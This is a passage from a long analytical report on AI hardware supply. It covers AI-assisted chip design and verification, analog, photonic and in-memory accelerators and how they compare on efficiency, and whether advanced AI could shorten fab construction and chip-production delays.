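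A very good design would also be worth more than one finished quickly. A chip with ten times the performance per wafer would be worth a 30-month wait, because a 16-month head start is worth less than a twofold gain in performance.

Nobody has shown that AI can find improvements of that size. The published gains from AlphaChip and AlphaEvolve concern parts of a chip.

### A chip for every model

If design became cheap, companies could order many more kinds of chip. Li (2026), in *Agent-Orchestration in Autonomous Chip Design*, argues that fully autonomous design would allow separate chips for different AI models, and for training and everyday use.

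Masks set a minimum cost. Krishna and colleagues put a set for TSMC's N2 process at more than $30 million. At $30 million, the masks add $30 per chip in a run of a million chips, but $3,000 per chip in a run of 10,000. A buyer might accept an extra $3,000 for an accelerator that costs tens of thousands of dollars, but not for a chip in a toy or a cheap drone. Older processes have cheaper masks.

Time is a bigger problem. Even if design were ten times faster, a chip for a particular model would arrive about 14 months after work on it began, and by then customers might want a newer model. Taalas avoids most of this delay by changing only two layers of an existing chip for each model, but that works only because the rest of the chip stays the same.

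OpenAI knows its own models and plans, so it had an unusually good opportunity to specialise, but it chose not to specialise very far. Shan and colleagues were surprised to find that Jalapeño wasn't tuned to one part of running a language model and performed well on all parts.

More chip designs wouldn't produce more wafers, so a company that made ten kinds of chip instead of one would have to divide the same capacity among them. Total computing would rise only if each chip did its own job much better than a general-purpose chip. The clearest benefits may come in robots and other small markets where nobody has thought a custom chip worth the cost.

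### Verification and software

Verification limits all these gains because it can delay a chip that is otherwise finished, unusual designs are harder to check, and every extra design needs its own checks.

Testing takes so long because even a simple circuit has a huge number of possible inputs. An adder for two 32-bit numbers has 2 to the power of 64 possible input pairs, or about 18 billion billion. When the Verkor agents designed such a circuit, they ran 918,000 tests, which covered about one pair in 20 trillion. Good tests concentrate on the cases most likely to fail, so this low coverage is less risky than it seems. Formal verification can also prove that a small circuit gives the right answer for every input, but that becomes much harder for large designs.

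Architect Labs used both methods on Redwood. It says its tests covered more than 95% of the code and of the situations it had planned to test, and that it found no faults when it moved the design to an FPGA. That's impressive for two weeks' work, but the untested few percent can still contain an expensive mistake.

Even a perfect proof shows only that the chip matches its specification. When Krishna and colleagues left out a target for the average number of clock cycles per instruction, their agents sometimes built a much slower processor that still met the specification. People therefore have to work out in detail what they want and check the result. The team found that human review was the main bottleneck in its later projects.

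A new chip also needs software, including a compiler and kernels, the small programs that carry out its calculations. Much existing AI software relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, so a company that buys chips from another maker may have to rewrite a lot of code. Richard Ho, OpenAI's hardware chief, argues in *Inside OpenAI's First Chip* (Lorica, 2026) that controlling more of the hardware stack could lower costs and improve performance.

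AI will probably solve the software problem sooner than the verification problem. Architect Labs' system wrote Redwood's firmware, drivers and kernels along with the hardware. A company can also fix faulty software after the chips have shipped, while a fault in the silicon may require new masks.

### Flaws that appear only in silicon

Some faults don't show up until a fab has made the chip. A mask flaw in Nvidia's Blackwell, for instance, reduced the number of working chips even though the logic was sound. Heat, voltage drops and small differences between transistors can also cause faults that a simulation misses.

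To find such faults, a company has to pay for masks and wait two to six months for first silicon. Three trials in a row on N2 would take 6 to 18 months, and the masks could cost more than $90 million. Several small test designs can share a set of masks, which makes each trial cheaper but no faster. Forethought expects AI to automate chip research later than software research, partly because chip research needs physical experiments.

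AI systems will therefore have to learn mostly from simulation, but an agent that searches through thousands of designs tends to pick the ones that the simulator overrates. If 1,000 designs are equally good and the simulator's estimates have random errors of about 5%, the design that looks best will seem about 16% better than it is. A more thorough search makes this worse unless the simulator also improves.

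FPGAs can replace some silicon trials. They run real software far faster than a simulator on an ordinary computer, so they are good at exposing mistakes in the logic. For VerTQ, Krishna and colleagues had too few simulation servers to test the full AI model on more than 64 tokens of text. Redwood can run whole models in real time on its FPGA.

But an FPGA imitates a circuit's function, not its physical construction, so testing on one shows little about the final chip's heat, yield or top speed. The best circuit for an FPGA may also differ from the best one for the final chip. When Verkor's agents designed an encryption circuit for both an FPGA and a 7 nm process, they chose very different structures, because the one that was fastest at 7 nm worked poorly on the FPGA.

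Size is another limit. VerTQ's layout spans three of the four dies in a large FPGA, so a full AI processor would need a great many FPGAs. Engineers can test one copy of each repeated block and then a few connected copies, but some faults may appear only when the whole chip is running.

Simulation should work best for chips on an established process, because the fab has already measured its transistors on many thousands of wafers. Automated design is therefore most promising where companies don't need a new fab or a new process. It is less reliable for new kinds of transistor or packaging.

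### Are the easy gains gone?

Those who expect large gains argue that people explore little of the possible design space. Chip companies spend more than $80 billion a year on design staff, according to 虎嗅网, and about 53% of them struggle to hire people who know the advanced design software. A team that needs two years per chip can try only a few ideas. Verkor's agents took several versions of VerCore all the way to a layout and found that one with a longer critical path, which looked riskier, could still run fast enough.

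Agents are also improving quickly. The first version of Design Conductor, from December 2025, was poor at architecture, and its makers thought it needed experienced architects to guide it. They say the version that used models from April 2026 could handle tasks 80 times as large and had largely overcome that weakness. Li argues that once people are no longer involved, the speed of the models will determine how fast chips are designed.

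Sceptics argue that engineers and ordinary software have already found most of the design improvements possible on a fixed manufacturing process. Fuchs and Wentzlaff's "accelerator wall" is the general version of this argument. Cheng's results support it for layout, where a commercial tool does well in minutes. Nvidia's largest gain in the last decade came from switching to numbers with fewer bits, and few gains of that kind remain.

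The sceptics are probably right about individual circuits, but their case is weaker for whole systems. Much of Blackwell's advantage over Hopper came from faster memory and connecting more processors. AI agents that can redesign chips, networks and software together may find more gains of that kind, though some would need more memory or packaging, which are already scarce.

Jalapeño beat Blackwell on work per watt, but that doesn't settle the argument, because TSMC makes Jalapeño on a newer process and OpenAI's engineers worked on it alongside the models. A better test would be to compare a manufactured chip that agents had designed from the architecture down with the best human design on the same process.

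## Could analog, photonic and in-memory AI chips be built in existing fabs?

One of these chips, Corsair from the start-up d-Matrix, went into full production in June 2026 on TSMC's established N6 process. It is a digital chip that multiplies numbers inside its own memory. But most chips that compute with analog currents need extra manufacturing steps, and chips that compute with light need separate production lines. None of the larger prototypes clearly beats Nvidia's GPUs on work per watt while running accurately.

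Engineers keep trying to build these chips because ordinary chips spend so much energy moving data. A GPU keeps a model's weights in memory and has to move them to its arithmetic circuits. The American photonics company Lightmatter says in *A New Kind of Computer* that this movement now takes at least as much energy and time as the computing itself. An in-memory chip multiplies where the weights are stored. A photonic chip multiplies with light, but it usually still fetches its numbers from electronic memory. If moving data takes half of all the energy, even multiplication that used no energy would only halve the total.

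### How a grid of memory cells multiplies

Most of a neural network's computation is multiplying lists of inputs by grids of weights. In an analog in-memory chip, each weight is the conductance of a memory cell, or how easily current flows through it. The chip applies each input as a voltage along one row of cells. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell equals the voltage times the conductance, so each cell does one multiplication. All the cells in a column feed the same wire, where their currents add up by Kirchhoff's current law.

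Suppose the inputs are 2, 1 and 3, and the chip represents them as 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 volts. Column A holds the weights 5, 10 and 2, and column B holds 1, 4 and 6, all stored as conductances in microsiemens (µS).

| Input voltage | Column A | Current in A | Column B | Current in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 V | 5 µS | 1.0 µA | 1 µS | 0.2 µA |
| 0.1 V | 10 µS | 1.0 µA | 4 µS | 0.4 µA |
| 0.3 V | 2 µS | 0.6 µA | 6 µS | 1.8 µA |
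| Sum on the wire | | 2.6 µA | | 2.4 µA |

Each 0.1 microamps represents one unit, so the results are 26 and 24. Ordinary arithmetic gives the same results: 2 × 5 + 1 × 10 + 3 × 2 = 26, and 2 × 1 + 1 × 4 + 3 × 6 = 24. The grid did all six multiplications at once without moving any weights.

The weakness is that a conductance is never exactly right. If the 10 µS cell drifted to 9 µS, column A would carry 2.5 microamps and the answer would be 25.

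The rest of the computer is digital, so the chip also needs a converter on every row to turn numbers into voltages and another on every column to turn currents back into numbers. A grid with n rows and n columns does n² multiplications but needs only 2n conversions, so a bigger grid spreads the conversion overhead over more multiplications. A 256 × 256 grid does 128 multiplications per conversion, compared with about two for a 9 × 3 grid.

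Bigger grids make the output harder to read, though. With 256 inputs of 8 bits each and 4-bit weights, the exact sum can be as high as 979,200. A 12-bit converter can distinguish only 4,096 levels, so it rounds the sum. A more precise converter takes more area, time or energy, which reduces the saving.

### What each design needs from a fab

| Design | Extra manufacturing | Process | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
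| d-Matrix Corsair (digital, in SRAM) | None | TSMC N6 | Volume shipments from summer 2026 |
| EnCharge EN100 (analog, SRAM with capacitors) | None | Technology demonstrated at 16 nm | Announced in May 2025 |
| Mythic (analog, flash memory) | Flash cells | 40 nm | Product brief from 2021 |
| Resistive memory (analog) | Resistive cells | 65 nm | Research |
| IBM's phase-change chip (analog) | Phase-change cells among the wiring | 14 nm | Research |
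| IBM and Micron's flash chip (analog) | A flash wafer bonded to the logic | 14 nm | Research |
| Lightelligence PACE (light) | A photonic chip and advanced packaging | 28 nm for the first version's control chip | Small sales of the second version |
| Lightmatter's processor (light) | A photonic chip and advanced packaging | 12 nm for the control chips | Research |
| Thin-film lithium niobate (light) | A film of a new optical material | Photonic process | Mostly research |

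SRAM is the fast memory found on every processor, so any fab that makes logic chips can make it. Bhoja (2025), presenting Corsair for d-Matrix, described an SRAM array that follows TSMC's normal 6 nm layout rules and avoids analog noise because it works entirely digitally.

EnCharge's analog chips add up electric charge on small metal capacitors instead of currents through memory cells. A capacitor's value depends mostly on the shape of the metal, which fabs control well. In a slide deck, EnCharge's Gopalakrishnan (2025) says the method needs no special process options, while rival memories require "costly, niche fab options". He has an interest in saying so, but the rival memories do need extra manufacturing steps.

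EnCharge began as a university project. Its chief executive, Verma, told Aerospace & Defense Technology that TSMC gave the researchers access to silicon for their trials (*In-Memory Computing Chip Is a Processing Breakthrough for On-Device AI Applications*). The company's product, the EN100, is for small devices so far. EnCharge AI (2025) reports that it performs more than 200 trillion operations per second (TOPS) within a laptop's power limits. That is about a tenth of what an H100 does at 8 bits.

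Flash, resistive, phase-change and magnetic memories keep their contents without power, and one cell can hold several bits. They need materials that a standard logic process doesn't include. IBM bought 14 nm wafers from a foundry with the transistors already in place, then added the memory cells at its research site in Albany, New York. An existing fab can do most of the manufacturing this way, but someone still has to build and run a second line for the memory cells. Mythic's flash chips reached the market earlier than most. *Scaling Up Analog CIM*, a November 2026 paper on simulating such chips, still cites a June 2021 product brief for Mythic's M1076.

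A photonic chip needs waveguides, which carry light across the silicon, and modulators, which dim it by a set amount. Silicon photonics lines already make these parts for data links. Lithium niobate is a newer option that can change light very quickly when a voltage is applied, and the German company Q.ANT builds processors with it. However, *Spatial‐Wavelength Multiplexing Error‐Controlled Photonic Analog Computing System* reports that a standard adjustment with a heater takes about 2.2 milliwatts on silicon, against hundreds of milliwatts on lithium niobate.

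The published lithium niobate processors are small. *120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate* describes a 2024 device with two modulators that reached 0.12 TOPS. *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* describes a September 2026 design with a 16 × 16 grid, which handles larger matrices one block at a time.

### IBM's analog chips

*A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of one of the most complete analog chips so far. The chip has 64 grids of 256 × 256 weights, or about 4.2 million weights, on a square of silicon 12 millimetres wide. Its memory cells contain a material that conducts well when it is crystalline and badly when it is glassy. To store a weight, the chip sends a pulse of current through a cell, measures the result and corrects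 it, up to 30 times. Each weight uses four cells, two for positive values and two for negative ones. The chip represents an input by the length of a voltage pulse, whereas the example above uses the pulse's height.

On CIFAR-10, a test in which a network sorts small pictures into ten classes, the chip got 92.81% right, compared with 93.67% for the same network in software. That's a small loss, but the team had prepared the network by adding noise to the weights during training. The stored weights were about as precise as digital weights of 3 to 4 bits, and they drift over time. The chip can rescale its results to correct for the average drift, but the cells drift at slightly different rates, so the errors still grow.

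The chip reaches 63.1 TOPS and 9.76 TOPS per watt in its fast mode, but all the accuracy tests used a slower mode that peaks at 16.1 TOPS and 2.48 TOPS per watt. These figures cover only the matrix multiplications, and an external circuit board had to carry the data from one layer of the network to the next.

Capacity was an even bigger problem. A language model with 70 billion weights would need almost 17,000 of these chips.

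In November 2026 IBM and Micron largely removed that obstacle. *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes how they bonded a 14 nm logic chip to a wafer of 3D flash, the many-layered memory used in solid-state drives. The result stores about 170 times as many weights per square millimetre as the phase-change chip. At that density, 70 billion weights would take about 14,000 square millimetres, or 18 chips the size of a large AI processor.

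This prototype reached 95.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 96.39% in software. The gap was wider on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, with 76.57% against 79.8%. Only the matrix multiplications ran on the chip, which reached 4.2 TOPS per watt with weights about as precise as 3-bit ones.

Each grid can use only one of its 48 tested layers at a time, so stacking more layers adds storage but not speed. The circuits around the memory take up about 20 times as much area as the memory. Narayanan and colleagues expect to shrink these circuits a good deal, because many are there for testing.

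Neither chip has run anything like a modern chatbot. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) notes that earlier analog studies of large language models stopped at 1 to 3 billion parameters, while DeepSeek R1 has hundreds of times as many. Small errors in one layer feed into the next, and nobody knows how well a much larger model would tolerate them.

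### Computing with light

In the simplest photonic multiplier, the brightness of a beam represents the input and the share of light that a modulator lets through represents the weight. A beam of brightness 4 that passes through a modulator set to 0.5 comes out at brightness 2. A detector that collects several beams adds up their brightness, much as the wire does with currents in an electronic grid.

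In April 2025, Nature published papers on two large photonic processors. *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (Hua, Divita and colleagues, 2025) describes PACE, a Lightelligence processor that multiplies by a 64 × 64 matrix and has more than 16,000 optical parts. In *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing*, Liu, Hua and colleagues (2026) put PACE's delay at 3 nanoseconds per multiplication and its average accuracy at 7.61 bits. They work for Lightelligence, so their assessment isn't independent.

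PACE was about a hundred times faster than commercial GPUs at one narrow task, solving certain optimisation puzzles. These puzzles suit it because each step depends on the last, so finishing each step quickly matters more than total output, and a bit of noise helps the search. Physics World reported that the inputs were binary (0 or 1). Even if PACE started a new multiplication every 3 nanoseconds, it would do just 2.7 TOPS.

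Lightmatter's processor is closer to an AI accelerator. It has four 128 × 128 optical grids and ran image recognition, the language model BERT and a program that plays Atari games. On CIFAR-10 it kept 97.8% of the accuracy of 32-bit arithmetic without retraining. It reaches that accuracy by giving each block of numbers a shared scaling factor and amplifying the weak analog signals before converting them. It also has to keep about a million optical parts stable as the temperature changes.

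All this control uses energy. The processor did 65.5 TOPS on 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light, or 0.82 TOPS per watt. Lightmatter counts these as 16-bit operations. At 16 bits, an H200 does about 1.4 TOPS per watt and is about 15 times as fast.

Smaller experiments show why scale matters for photonics. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a 9 × 3 grid built on the silicon photonics line of imec, a Belgian research centre. A single reading had an error of about 19%. Averaging four readings reduced this to 11% but took four times as long. The system correctly classified 98.1% of handwritten digits but only 72% of a sample of 400 CIFAR-10 pictures.

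Its efficiency was just 0.022 TOPS per watt, based on the team's estimate of its power draw. Converters and amplifiers accounted for most of that power. In an n × n grid, their number grows with n while the number of multiplications grows with n², so a larger grid should be much more efficient, although light losses and noise also grow. Meyer and colleagues calculate that a 32 × 32 grid using four colours of light could reach 8.2 TOPS.

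Accuracy also falls at higher speeds. A silicon chip in *On-chip 1 TOPS Hyperdimensional Photonic Tensor Core* (2026) classified flowers in a tiny standard dataset correctly 93.3% of the time, but only 83.3% at its top speed of 0.96 TOPS.

### Microsoft's optical computer

Microsoft tried to avoid most of the conversions. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine that sends light from 16 tiny LEDs to 16 detectors through a panel of adjustable pixels, which hold the weights. Analog circuits process the result and feed it back to the LEDs. The signal goes round this loop about every 20 nanoseconds, and the machine converts it into digital numbers only when it stops changing.

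The loop also reduces the effect of noise, because each pass pulls the signal back towards the right answer. The machine recognised handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and it nearly always gave the same label as a digital simulation of itself. But it holds only 256 weights at a time, at 9-bit precision, so the team ran 16 small networks one after another to reach 4,096.

The paper's figure of 500 TOPS per watt is a projection for a machine with 100 million weights, about 390,000 times as many as the laboratory machine had. The projection assumes 25 optical modules that draw 800 watts in total and run at 2 gigahertz. In the experiments, the answer should have settled after 180 nanoseconds, but the team sampled it for 6,400 nanoseconds to reduce noise.

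If the projection held for a whole system and the price per operation fell as much, it would easily pass the ten-year test for a trend break. But at 25 modules per 100 million weights, a 70-billion-weight model would need 17,500 modules, each about 4 centimetres across. The machine also suits models that apply the same weights repeatedly until the output settles, which most current language models don't do.

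### How the efficiency figures compare

| Chip | TOPS per watt | What the figure covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H200 | 5.65 with sparsity, about 2.8 without | Maker's peak figures for the whole processor |
| IBM's phase-change chip, fast mode | 9.76 | Matrix multiplication |
| IBM's phase-change chip, accurate mode | 2.48 | Matrix multiplication |
| IBM and Micron's flash chip | 4.2 | Matrix multiplication |
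| Mythic's 40 nm flash chip | 5.2 | Matrix multiplication |
| 65 nm resistive chip | 20.7 | One small array |
| 16 nm digital SRAM chip | 62.84 | One small array, without reloading weights |
| Lightmatter's processor | 0.82 | Electrical and optical power |
| Meyer and colleagues' processor | 0.022 | Demonstrated design, estimated power |
| Microsoft's optical computer | 500 | Projection for a far larger machine |

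The highest measured figures come from very small arrays. The resistive chip holds about 66,000 weights and ran a simple digit-recognition network. The SRAM chip holds about 131,000, so running a large model on it would require constantly loading new weights. Narayanan and colleagues point out that the chip's figure leaves out the energy used for this loading.

The GPU's number is biased the other way in one respect, because it includes power for the H200's memory, which most of the others leave out. But GPUs run far below their peak when they have to wait for weights. An analog chip already has the weights in place, so its advantage on such jobs could be larger than the table suggests. The comparison also makes the H200's design look somewhat better than it is, since Nvidia uses a far newer process than IBM's 14 nm.

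Settling this would require running the same large model on both and measuring the power each draws at the wall. IBM, Micron and the photonics companies haven't published such a test.

### Light between chips

AI data centres already use photonics, mainly to carry data. An optical link converts a chip's output into light, sends it through a fibre or waveguide, and converts it back at the other end. The GPUs still do all the multiplication. A link only has to distinguish 0 from 1, or among a few signal levels, so it can tolerate noise that would spoil an analog calculation.

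Lightmatter now concentrates on links between chips. It says in the foreword to its article on the photonic processor that today's problem is connecting millions of chips. Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* describes partnerships with GlobalFoundries and Amkor that are meant to bring these links to high-volume manufacturing. In late 2025, the company showed four racks of production hardware for the links.

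Lightelligence, formally Shanghai Xizhi Technology, sells both optical links and optical computing hardware. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) lists revenue of 60.7 million yuan from links and 19.1 million yuan (under $3 million) from optical computing. The links connect a cluster of several thousand GPUs, and the company's computing card, PACE 2, runs the door-access system at its own offices.

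PACE 2 improves on the first version. Lightelligence's *PACE 2* page lists a 128 × 128 matrix, 8-bit output and more than 40,000 optical parts. The company has also taped out PACE 3, designed for large AI models. Its photonic half had come back from the fab by the time of the results, but the company hadn't yet tested the complete system.

Even an optimistic forecast has optical chips gaining market share slowly. In a report on Lightelligence's stock market listing, China Daily (2026) cited an estimate by the consultancy Frost & Sullivan that optical chips have less than 0.5% of mainland China's market for running AI models and could reach 20% by 2040.

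Links could improve AI hardware much sooner by extending the fast connections inside a Blackwell rack to larger groups of processors. That gain would come from ordinary digital chips made with an existing manufacturing process.

### How much could older fabs add?

The best argument for analog, photonic and in-memory chips is that they could use wafers Nvidia doesn't need. Processes at 14 nm and above don't use EUV, and N6 uses little. If older fabs have spare capacity, AI chips made there would add to the world's computing power without waiting for ASML to deliver more EUV machines.

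But a chipmaker would need about four wafers of 14 nm logic, plus the flash, to match the peak speed of one wafer of H100s, and the weights would be less precise. Based on Narayanan and colleagues' estimate of the area their circuits need, the IBM and Micron chip does 0.58 TOPS per square millimetre, compared with about 2.5 for an H100. Using the older wafers might still be worthwhile if they were cheap and plentiful, especially for a company that couldn't get HBM, because the flash would hold the weights. The system would still need ordinary memory for the text it is working on.

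Corsair is further along. Converge Digest reports that it needs neither HBM nor CoWoS, both of which are scarce. Its drawback is limited memory. ServeTheHome's *d-Matrix Corsair In-Memory Computing For AI Inference at Hot Chips 2025* (2025) reports that each card has eight small chips with 2 gigabytes of SRAM in total. It would take 144 cards to match the 288 gigabytes on one of Nvidia's GB300 processors.

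A full rack has 64 cards and can hold a model of up to 100 billion parameters in SRAM, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). DeepSeek R1, with 8-bit weights, would fill more than five racks. d-Matrix says that SRAM makes its system up to ten times as fast as chips with HBM, but higher speed for each user doesn't necessarily mean more output per wafer. Corsair looks most useful for smaller models that have to answer quickly, such as voice assistants.

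Older fabs would help less with photonic chips, because the control chip is only part of the product. Lightelligence blames the slow growth of large photonic chips on immature manufacturing and a shortage of advanced packaging that can handle optics. A photonic line also can't use the same wafers for both computing chips and optical links.

Software would slow adoption too. Lightmatter's processor and Meyer and colleagues' system both accept networks written in PyTorch, a standard AI programming tool, so developers don't have to start from scratch. Accuracy is a harder problem, because IBM's phase-change chip needed networks trained to expect noise. In November 2026, researchers were still working on ways to avoid such retraining, as in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026). A company like OpenAI could train its own models for a noisy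 chip, but this would be much harder for a cloud provider that serves hundreds of other people's models.

AI might speed up some of this work, for example by designing better converters or finding number formats that tolerate noise. It would still have to wait for fabricated chips more often than designers of digital chips do, because the errors come from each cell's physical behaviour. IBM described its phase-change chip in December 2022, and its flash successor is still a laboratory prototype four years later. A commercial version would need a production line that can bond the two wafers and produce the same conductances in millions of cells every time. Qualifying a new process usually takes years, a wait that d-Matrix avoided by using only SRAM.

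## Could advanced AI shorten the physical delays themselves?

Very capable AI could probably shorten many of these delays, some much more than others. On optimistic assumptions, a new fab might take two to three years from the start of construction to full output, compared with three to five today. With plenty of skilled robots, it might take one and a half to two. The supply of EUV machines would be harder to increase quickly, because adding the people and equipment that make them is slow too.

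### Why things take so long

The delays have six main causes. In the table, "AI alone" means AI that can think, plan and give instructions but relies on people and existing machines for physical work.

| Cause | Example | AI alone | AI with robots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking and planning | Designing a chip, or tracing a defect to its source | Could remove most of the delay | Little further gain |
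| Coordination and permits | 12 to 18 months for some American air permits | Could prepare applications quickly, but officials still decide | Little further gain |
| Commercial caution | TSMC's flat spending on capacity in 2023 and 2024 | Could help by convincing suppliers that demand will last | Little further gain |
| Skilled labour | 30 to 40 million hours of work to build a large fab | Could guide less experienced workers | Could remove most of the delay |
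| Machine capacity | About 70 EUV machines in 2026 | Could get more out of existing machines | Could build more machines, over several years |
| Physical and chemical rates | Reliability tests that last 1,000 hours | Could make some tests unnecessary | Little further gain |

A single wait often has several causes. For example, a wafer spends most of its time in the fab waiting in queues, and AI could shorten those queues without changing any chemistry. In a standard approximation from queueing theory, the average wait is proportional to the variability of arrivals and processing times. Suppose a wafer needs 25 days of processing and spends 75 days waiting. If better scheduling and maintenance halved the variability, the total would fall from 100 days to about 63, with no loss of output.

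*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* (Binder, 2026) estimates how far delays could fall in a fully automated economy. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, assumes that robot crews work around the clock and excludes all regulatory delays and order backlogs. Because of backlogs, a power transformer can take years to arrive, even though it takes only about three months to make.

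Binder cuts the wafer cycle from 90 days to 30. A 70-layer chip needs about 15 to 47 days of processing alone, so wafers would hardly wait between steps, which seems very optimistic for a busy fab. Binder also leaves out backlogs, which makes less sense in a sudden boom. If AI made computing power far more valuable, more companies would order EUV machines and the queue for them would grow.

### How fast can big projects go?

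Some large projects have gone up much faster than fabs, which take about 21 months on average even in Taiwan. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* reports that Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, and Patel says Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months. But a car factory doesn't need a cleanroom or a floor that barely vibrates, so these projects don't show that anyone could build a fab in six months.

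Wartime shipbuilding shows how much builders can speed up the same job. American shipyards took about eight months to deliver the first Liberty cargo ship in 1941, but by 1943 they averaged only about six weeks per ship. They welded together large, separately built sections and made more than 2,700 ships to nearly the same design. Fab builders already use some prefabrication, but they build far fewer fabs than the shipyards built ships, and the tools keep changing, so they get less practice at the same job.

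The gap between American and Taiwanese build times also shows that physical limits don't cause all of the delay. Forethought expects the delays to shrink as AI speeds up technological progress. Once companies had used up the quicker ways to improve AI, they would have more reason to look for faster ways to build fabs.

Commercial caution about expanding capacity could disappear without any new technology. Van Gerven's *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing* (2026) reports that ASML could meet only about half of demand at the peak of the Covid boom. ASML then prepared an expansion that it could start when needed, which was well under way by April 2026. Elon Musk complained that the maximum rate at which chipmakers were "comfortable expanding" was much lower than he wanted.

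ASML's chief executive promised in April to avoid becoming the bottleneck "by all possible means". Six months later, ASML said it couldn't fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028. Its preparation helped, but even a company willing to grow has to train people, expand its suppliers and build the machines.

### Why the delays might not shrink much

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that AI won't quickly remove the physical limits on chip production. They estimate a 46% chance that the world could build enough chips and power plants by 2043 for AI to do much of the world's work, assuming the AI itself was good and cheap enough.

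They point out that the wait depends on the size of the order. A cloud company can rent out ten GPUs in seconds, but a thousand may take it weeks or months to order and install. Ten million would require new fabs, which they say take three to five years. A billion would also require more engineers, toolmakers and power plants. Companies can do much of that work in parallel, but they have to build "chains of tools to build tools to build tools" in sequence.

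Their main evidence is the chip shortage of 2020 to 2023. In 2021 carmakers produced about 11 million fewer vehicles than they otherwise would have and lost an estimated $210 billion in revenue. Chips for cars were only about a tenth of the market and didn't need the newest processes, yet the industry couldn't catch up within three years. In late 2022, some chipmaking tools took 24 to 30 months to arrive.

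The shortage is good evidence that chip supply reacts slowly, but weaker evidence of how fast it could react. Many carmakers had cancelled chip orders when sales collapsed in 2020, so chipmakers had reason to doubt that the new demand would last. Chipmakers also had no AI capable of taking over much of the planning.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did give a 5% chance that the world could increase wafer production for AI by 85% a year for 15 years, if it needed that many wafers. TSMC's output of AI wafers has grown almost that fast since 2022, but mostly because AI took a larger share of existing capacity. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had expected such a shift and thought it could increase Nvidia's production about a hundredfold. AI wafer output has risen only 11-fold, but Patel thinks there is already little capacity left for AI to take.

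They give several reasons why AI might not help much:

- **Early AI may not be clever enough.** They expect the first systems with general human abilities to be human-like or somewhat better, and doubt that these could immediately solve problems that thousands of smart people have worked on for decades. AI has since begun to prove long-standing open problems in mathematics, as Binder (2026) notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. That weakens their argument for problems that need only thought. But a computer can check a proof, while a new manufacturing step needs a trial in a fab.
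- **Fabs and power plants need scarce materials.** Binder replies that mining is only about 1% of the output of a fast-growing automated economy, so even much higher costs would do little to slow it. His reply is convincing for common metals. It is less so for very pure gases and chemicals, where the shortage may be of purification plants.
- **AI may arrive too late.** If very capable AI appears shortly before 2043, it will have little time to build anything. This matters for their forecast, but it doesn't show that AI would be slow once it arrived.

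Patel's point that only a few specialists at Zeiss can make the EUV mirrors is harder to answer. AI could coach new workers, but it would first have to learn the work itself. Forethought says specialists in chip technology often pass their knowledge from master to apprentice, which leaves AI companies with little to train on. Zeiss could record its experts at work, but it would have to be willing to share some of its most valuable knowledge.

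Physical trials will also remain, although AI could reduce their number by ruling out bad ideas in simulation and learning more from each result. When one experiment depends on the result of another, the fab still has to run them in order.

### What AI already does in chip factories

Chipmakers and toolmakers already use AI and faster computing for several of these jobs. The most developed use is mask correction. Light blurs and distorts fine patterns, so engineers change the shapes on a mask to make the printed pattern come out right. Calculating those changes for a whole chip takes a lot of computing.

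ASML (2026) says it has used AI for this work for more than a decade. In January 2026, ASML and a customer completed early validation of a generative AI tool that ASML developed with the French company Mistral AI. ASML also uses AI to find faults in its EUV machines and tune their light source.

Nvidia sells cuLitho, software that runs the mask calculations on GPUs. Quartz (2026) reports that TSMC uses it along with other Nvidia tools for chemistry simulation, process control, defect inspection and factory scheduling. 이 (2026), in *엔비디아·지멘스, 차세대 AI 칩 노광 연산 최대 12배 가속… '칼리버·큐리소' 결합*, reports on an October announcement about combining cuLitho with mask software from Siemens. At Intel, several AI agents have been monitoring important fab equipment, according to 이 (2026) in *인텔 팹에 들어간 '에이전틱 AI'…이상 감지 30% 단축·750만 달러 절감*.

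| Task | Reported effect | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mask calculation with cuLitho | 45 to nearly 60 times faster | Tests by Nvidia and TSMC, reported in 2024 |
| Mask calculation with cuLitho | 20 to 50% lower cost or shorter cycle time | Benchmarks from Nvidia and TSMC, reported in 2026 |
| Mask calculation with cuLitho and Siemens software | Up to 12 times faster | Companies' announcement, 2026 |
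| Simulating the chemistry of new materials | Up to 50 times faster | Benchmarks from Nvidia and TSMC, reported in 2026 |
| Finding certain faults in ASML's machines | More than 70% faster, with engineers' accuracy | Early pilots, 2026 |
| Spotting anomalies in Intel's equipment | 30% faster | Eight months of use, 2026 |

The two sets of cuLitho figures look very different, but the 2024 figures from Nvidia measure calculation speed, whereas the 2026 figures measure cost or cycle time. A calculation can run 50 times as fast without its cost falling nearly as much, for example if the GPUs cost more than the processors they replace. Much of the speedup also comes from GPUs rather than AI.

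Nvidia says cuLitho can process a mask overnight instead of in two weeks. That would save only about 4% of the year or so between tape-out and high-volume production. It could save more during the development of a new process, and Nvidia argues that faster mask processing shortens the whole development cycle. If engineers needed six rounds of 10 to 20 weeks, with two weeks of mask calculation before each round, eliminating those two weeks would cut the total time by about 9 to 17%.

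The savings inside the fab are also modest so far. Intel's agents saved about $7.5 million a year in one case, which is less than 0.04% of the cost of a large new fab.

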